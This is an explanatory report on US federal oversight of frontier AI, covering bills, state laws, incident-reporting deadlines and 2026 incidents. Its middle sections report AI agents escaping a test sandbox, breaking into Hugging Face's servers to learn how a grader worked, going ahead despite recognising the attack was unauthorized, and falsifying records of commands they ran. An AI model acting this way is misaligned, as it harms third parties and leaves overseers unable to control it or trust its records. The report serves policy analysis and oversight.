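# Whether the United States Needs Federal Oversight of Frontier AI to Respond to Large-Scale Harms

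## What federal oversight would involve, and what the law requires now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Legislators call the companies that train such models frontier developers; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best-known American ones. The developers use the models in their own research and sell access to customers, who use them to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

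Federal oversight would mean legal duties on those companies and a national agency with the power to enforce them. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such statute. Three states have passed their own laws, the White House relies on an executive order and the companies' cooperation, and members of Congress have proposed several competing bills.

### Frontier models, deployment and internal use

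"Among the most capable" is too vague for a statute, so several bills set a numerical threshold instead. The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), a House bill of July 2026, covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, and training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a good data-center processor, would take nearly 3,200 years to reach that total, while 10,000 of them would take just under four months.

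According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, and a developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, differed from the state laws because it would have exempted every company with revenue of $50 million or less. That exemption would have covered even a well-funded laboratory that had no product to sell yet.

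Training computation is an imperfect measure of capability. As training methods improve, a later model may match today's best with less computation and fall below the thresholds. The July bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by rule. That would help if they covered too many harmless models, but it would not address dangerous models below them.

Deployment means making a model available to people or firms outside the developer. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, including testing, before it is deployed or if it never is. If legal duties began only at deployment, a company could run a new model on its own computers for months, and let it write the company's code, before any duties applied. Models can also cause harm before release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,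 2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer's duty to publish a report on a new model would begin at deployment, while the government's emergency powers would also cover internal use.

### What counts as a large-scale harm

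A large-scale harm is death or serious injury to many people, or damage in the billions of dollars, from one event or a linked series of events. The FRONTIER Act's test is more exact: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributed. The model must also have contributed in one of these ways:

- It gave help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyberweapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
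- It acted without meaningful human oversight, and what it did was a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition covers only harm from a "single incident." If thousands of unconnected scammers used the same model to steal a total of $2 billion, the definition would probably not cover the loss, because no one theft would come near the threshold. The Great American AI Act draft had no such limit, as FPF noted, but the state laws do.

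The bills also define a lower trigger for reporting, the critical safety incident, because a law that required reports only after fifty deaths would be of little use. Under the July FRONTIER Act, this includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Theft of weights would be reportable even if nobody had been hurt. According to FPF, the state definitions are narrower on this point because they require actual death, injury or property loss. A near miss may therefore be reportable under one law but not another.

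### The steps of a response

If an AI agent escaped a developer's test environment and disabled the patient records of several hospital chains, the response would begin only when someone noticed. The hospitals would see only that their computers had failed, and might have no reason to suspect an AI. The developer might recognize the cause from its logs, but only if it had kept them and someone read them. A standing safety duty, which is a continuing legal obligation on a developer, can require it to monitor its models, including those used internally. The next step is reporting, and the law has to specify which events must be reported, to which office and by what deadline.

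Someone must then investigate. The developer holds most of the evidence, so an outside investigator needs a legal right to the records, the staff and the model itself. The agent usually has to be contained before the findings are ready. In most cases the developer will shut it down voluntarily. An emergency order is for cases where the developer refuses, delays or disputes the danger. It is a temporary government order to suspend or restrict a model already in use.

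Correcting the harm means that the developer repairs the fault and someone pays for the damage. The developer can be required to make the repair before the model returns to service, and liability law determines who pays. Preventing a repeat requires rules that apply before the next incident: ongoing safety duties, outside audits, or licensing, under which a company must get government approval before releasing a model.

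An emergency order also has a physical limit, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it. An order to the developer can stop the model only if no one else has the weights. If thieves have taken them or the developer has published them, other copies can keep running after the developer shuts down its servers. Supporters of emergency powers and supporters of licensing disagree partly about how many dangerous models will be impossible to recall by the time anyone knows they are dangerous.

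### The law in early December 2026

General federal law already applies to AI companies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into other people's computers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. But Congress has not required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal office, assigned any agency to investigate them, or created a procedure for withdrawing a model.

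An executive order of June 2026 partly filled this gap by setting up voluntary testing of frontier models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to displace state safety laws before they changed their minds in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual skill at cyberattacks.

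The administration now seems to expect more of developers than the order's voluntary terms do. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say a Senate licensing bill would, in effect, write the administration's current approach into law. If they are right, companies already seek a form of approval before release, though no statute sets the standard, the timetable or the right of appeal. Such an arrangement can be quick, but a president can also end it abruptly.

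Binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits the risks of its models.

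### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, both to promote the industry and to regulate it, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Few have moved far. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That same week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a Senate vote on the kill switch bill, a safety bill from Sen. Josh Hawley or a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

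The table lists the main proposals on frontier models by date. A discussion draft is a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | September 2025 | Introduced | Require developers to take part in a federal testing program before deployment |
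| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft; led to the FRONTIER Act | Set federal frontier rules, write CAISI into law and displace state AI laws for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | July 23, 2026 | In committee | Require incident reports and audits, and allow emergency orders |
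| AI kill switch bill | Sen. John Kennedy (R-La.) | September 2026 | Planned for introduction September 16 | Provide a means of shutting AI systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) | September 2026 | Introduced | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | November 19, 2026 | Summary released | Keep a Commerce Department regulator and leave stronger state laws in place |
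| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D-Va.), Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) | Outline November 19, draft early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Place government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) | December 3, 2026 | Announced for introduction that day | Require approval before release |

A further proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, concerns the reporting step, as its title indicates.

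The FRONTIER Act has the most complicated history. Obernolte and Trahan first published a draft of the Great American AI Act, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's early complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, with two more sponsors from each party. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, but Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

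These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that the new majority is interested in the issue. President Trump can still veto legislation, however, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A frontier AI statute in 2027 therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes, which makes Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act more important than a single House vote.

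Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after passage, but Hashim and colleagues calculate that most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Even if the president signed the bill in January, most of its duties would not begin until the middle of 2028.

### Where people stand

Some opposition to a new statute comes from outside the industry and the political right. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, that officials could use existing laws, and that the companies' heavy spending may explain talk of a slowdown better than safety concerns do.

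Others want developers to publish and report, but would require little more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took roughly that position for his state. He vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, saying that it protects the public while letting the industry grow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

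Obernolte's July bill goes further, combining reporting and audits with emergency powers. The case for this combination is that a government that can halt a dangerous model has less need to approve every model in advance. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has praised the bill.

Schiff would require approval before a model is released. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argues that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat that mistake. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose something similar. Under their draft, a model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. Maloy, the Republican among them, said companies ought to show they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used.

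Sanders and Casar want a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The argument for a ban is that nobody could contain or correct a system that outmatched the people in charge of it, so the ban must come before anyone builds one. Under a milder provision in the SAFE AI Act draft, CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI's powers would in effect extend to banning fully automated AI research.

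The companies' positions are hard to place on this scale. In September, Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". A month later, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and arguably a legal obstacle to stopping a dangerous release.

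Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, divides people who otherwise agree. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so much state law. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. By December, the three leading bills (the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act) would all leave stronger state laws in force.

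## Harms and near misses so far, and who responded

Nobody has traced a mass-casualty event to a frontier model. The argument for a fast public response therefore rests on smaller harms and near misses, several of which occurred in 2026. The two most important are a break-in by OpenAI's models in July and a set of cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5. The victim of the break-in noticed it first, and OpenAI identified its own role a week later. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses themselves and told the US government before the public.

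### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could find and use security flaws in software. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that act on a computer by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment with no internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The incident that followed involved Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

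The first warning signs came two months earlier. The account below draws mainly on OpenAI's August 26 technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents leave notes for one another on a shared server and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this in late May |
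| June 26–27 | Agents in a test take administrator control of the server, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI's on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 4–7 | The server fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI takes it offline, adds protections and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff know of the takeover, but the leaders of the response do not see what the agents' messages mean |
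| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers until Hugging Face cuts them off | Hugging Face, which does not know whose model it is |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, having also told law enforcement | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own agents |
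| July 19 | Agents gain administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and an alert starts an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems and took about 17,600 actions that it could recover, according to a later Hugging Face account quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

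Hugging Face contained the attack itself. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When staff gave the attack records to commercial frontier models for analysis, the models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights. A smaller company might not have had the hardware or staff to do that.

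Reports conflicted on how and when OpenAI learned of the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. Reuters' sources, cited in IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said the company did not know about the attack until it was over. The technical report mostly reconciles the two accounts. The July 19 alert was internal, but it concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. They made the connection the next day, a week after the break-in had ended, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

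It is less clear when the federal government found out. During the week of OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. No statute required OpenAI to tell any federal office before it told the public, and public accounts do not establish whether it did.

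California's new law, SB 53, did not apply either. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California later sued OpenAI over the hack, and the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain their models.

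A federal rule that began at deployment would not have covered these agents either. The main model was never going to be deployed, so a duty to test or report on it before release would never have applied. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the copies in the test ran without the production safeguards that customers' copies have. OpenAI's technical report concludes that those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

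### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two outside groups examine the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

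OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check their methods. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had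 no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This differs from OpenAI's first account, which said the models were trying to get the test solutions themselves. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped models that already had them.

The agents' reasoning also shows that some identified the attack as unauthorized but went ahead. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, until another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

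In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also interfered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one it ran. The examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader, not people. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases. Anyone who investigates a future incident will need evidence from outside the agents' transcripts.

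OpenAI gave the investigators generous access, including about 1,300 full transcripts, and twice invited them back to fill gaps, for a total of six days on site. But it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main research model. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own response, the later attack on its internal systems, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and editing. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about losing future invitations.

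### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the December case, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The case involved no break-in or misbehaving agent. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement names no affected algorithm.

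The public learned about it in stages. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on some of the newer cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to that newer cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

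Many readers were understandably confused, because Anthropic had just published an attack on the kind of cryptography that the NSA was telling people to adopt, and the agency did not say whether its warning was related to that result. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, also took the NSA to be disagreeing with the rest of the government about the urgency. The two messages can both be right, because the NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later, which is a serious problem for military secrets but a small one for most people's online purchases.

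On Thursday, December 3, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The agency had heard about it from its US partner through classified channels. Bitcoin had plunged and cybersecurity shares had soared by the time the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements on Saturday, December 5. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe those statements as an attempt to avoid repeating the week's "chaotic rollout".

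An order to suspend the models would have helped little here. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so other researchers, including hostile ones, may find them too. This is more likely given that two companies found them separately. The remedy is to replace the affected algorithms, which both companies now plan to finish doing in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

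The government could help by receiving confidential reports, checking them and warning the right people in the right order. It received and checked the reports without any new statute, but it handled the warnings badly. The reports were also in keeping with the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed on September 29. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred to the companies' commitments under the Accord in his statement on Saturday. But those commitments are voluntary, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. And because the discovery dates are secret, the public cannot check how prompt the companies were.

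### Misuse of models on sale

Both of those cases began inside a developer, but people have also used publicly available models to commit crimes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in a hacking campaign against about 30 targets.

In a second case, one person with no known government backing used two companies' AI systems to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. A wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, notes that a campaign on that scale would previously have needed a team. Gambit Security, an outside firm, disclosed the attack in February 2026 after recovering the attacker's materials.

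A person chose the targets in both campaigns. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes the July break-in as the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, picked a target and carried out the whole attack alone. Existing law deals more easily with misuse, since there is a person to prosecute and the developer can close the attacker's account. That approach is limited when an attacker splits the work between two companies' models, as in the Mexican case, because each company sees only part of the work and has no routine way to learn what the other saw.

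Officials and developers both expect more such attacks. In June, soon after the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable model, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that models capable of devastating cyberattacks were only months away (Basford Canales, *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*). An August letter signed by AI developers made a similar prediction (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). These developers have some interest in the warning because they sell cyber defense as well as the models that make it necessary, but the July break-in makes it hard to dismiss.

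None of these cases involved a biological weapon. Concern about biological weapons rests on tests of what models know and on experts' judgment of how much that knowledge would help an attacker, which is weaker evidence than an incident. But the potential harm is much larger and, unlike damage to a server, can't be repaired.

### Why the counts cannot give a rate

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of AI agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Volunteers and researchers also compile public databases of AI incidents, largely from news reports. These sources cannot show whether serious incidents are becoming more common per model or per task.

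Incident counts depend on which companies disclose their incidents. OpenAI's agents were escaping their restrictions in May, but a database built from news reports could not have attributed anything to them until the announcement on July 21. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden spike that summer, much of it because companies had checked their records and decided to disclose what they found.

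There is also no settled way to count incidents. The July break-in could count as one incident, or as four or more, since the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account on another service. Another option is to count the 700 agents that took part.

Even an agreed count of incidents would need a denominator, such as the number of agent runs or hours of use, which developers do not routinely publish. Better monitoring also makes the trend harder to interpret, because a company that starts looking for escapes will find more of them. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. Without that, a rising count could mean that models are getting more dangerous, that companies are getting more honest, or both.

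### Whether the existing response was enough

A skeptic can accept all of these facts and still see no need for a federal regulator. Nobody died, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face stopped the attack within days. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, shut down a valuable research model and published a long account of its mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security controls. The companies found the cryptographic weaknesses by testing their models before release, as a regulator would want, and gave the government time to prepare.

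The skeptic can also argue that an emergency order would not have shortened the July break-in. The break-in ended on July 13, and nobody knew until July 20 that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so an official with the power to suspend a model would not have known which one to suspend. OpenAI did not need an order once it knew the agents were its own.

That argument is right about the days of the attack but weaker on the weeks before. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and it resumed testing on July 7 with the same kind of agents. Axios quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's staff did not have to explain the decision to carry on to anyone outside the company.

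The good outcome also depended on circumstances that may not recur. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and they attacked an AI company that had its own detection tools and enough computing power to investigate. The attack also declined partly for unplanned reasons. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, ended at about the same time early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. The owners of those models may be less willing or able to shut them down.

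Disclosure depended on goodwill and some pressure. Hugging Face chose to publish, and OpenAI could have stayed silent longer. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, other AI executives were already demanding more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI gave a fuller account a month later. That record is better than many industries', but a company facing a lawsuit or a stock offering would have strong reasons to disclose less.

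A reporting law would not necessarily have done better. If California's 15-day deadline had covered the takeover that OpenAI's staff found on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

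## Reporting and investigating incidents

Under a shorter deadline of 72 hours, a report on the takeover that OpenAI's staff found on July 5 would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If the clock had started at the first alert on June 27, the report would have been due on June 30. An earlier report would not have helped much, though, unless the law treated the takeover as an incident and an official read the report in time to ask questions.

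### A report under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control of the model, and the model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Only the second requires actual harm. The bill does not define "loss of control", although whether most of the July events qualify depends on that definition. A broad reading would cover any agent that leaves its test environment, while a narrow one would exclude any case in which the developer could still switch off the servers. The exemption for tests applies only to deception, so OpenAI could not have used it for the takeover. It might still have argued that hacking by agents in a hacking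 test was not a loss of control.

The 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain and has not finished its own inquiry. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours of discovery. It is unclear whether the developer must then also report to the Commerce Department, because the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. If not, the most urgent incidents could be reported to the police or the FBI but not to the AI regulator.

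The report could be very short. It must state the date, why the event qualifies, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It does not have to describe what the model did, which outside systems it reached, or whether the danger is over, unless the regulator adds those items by regulation, which the bill allows but does not require.

The reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer. Members of the public could also file confidential reports, but the Under Secretary could choose whether to read those. The bill sets no deadline for the review and does not require any action afterward. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Developers in the "large" category would also have to send a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

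A developer that reported late would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million, about a week's revenue for a company at the "very large" threshold. The US attorney general could sue to collect the penalty, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in.

The reports would be confidential, so the public would learn little from them directly. The Under Secretary would send Congress and the president anonymized totals once a year, starting by January 2028. Yet one supporter of the bill, in a July release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, called the escape from OpenAI's test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." If the bill had been in force in July, officials would have heard about the escape sooner, but Hugging Face might not have.

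### How the deadlines compare

The main alternative in the House is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran thought a separate reporting bill might win bipartisan support and move faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

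The table compares the two bills with the state laws, as FPF described them, and with European and US cybersecurity rules. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation per day |
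| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | $2 million per violation per day |
| California SB 53 | Law | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
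| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | US law; deadlines bind once CISA's final rule takes effect | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No fixed fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |
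| SEC cyber disclosure rule | In force | 4 business days after the company decides an incident is material | Ordinary securities-law penalties |

The European deadlines vary with the harm. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates and a final report. Reporting in stages allows for what a company can know at each point, but companies get twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, which is hard to defend if the same model could cause another death that week.

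The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. The SEC rule gives a company four business days from when it decides an incident is material, so a company can gain time by deciding slowly, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay. The FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from a "reasonable belief," which is harder to postpone. But a developer that keeps poor logs, or does not read them, may never learn the facts that would lead it to such a belief.

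The November revision of the FRONTIER Act addresses this gap by covering incidents that a developer should have known about, so a company could no longer protect itself by not looking for them. Regulators and courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which is difficult in a field where the best companies missed warnings for weeks. A company unsure of the standard would probably report too much, which would make more work for whoever reads the reports but is safer than reporting too little.

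The revision also covers near misses, as Moran's bill already does. Under the bill's definition, a developer would have to report an event that was reasonably likely to cause serious danger and failed to do so only because of something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill or luck. This would probably include an agent stealing a password to a hospital network that had expired the day before. The developer would not have to report the event under that clause if its own monitoring blocked the agent at the last moment, and officials might never learn how close the agent came to causing serious danger.

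Moran's bill also differs in covering some discoveries about what a model can do, even if nothing has happened yet. A developer would have to report a model that could materially speed up large-scale cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, or that had shown, unprompted, that it could automate AI research with serious implications for security. The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December could plausibly qualify. They would probably not meet any of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers, since nobody stole weights or lost control of a model.

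### Aviation: one office collects, another investigates

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

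The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such close calls. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It still does so through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove the names. The agency then publishes the lessons and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards.

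People who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people in aviation trust the arrangement.

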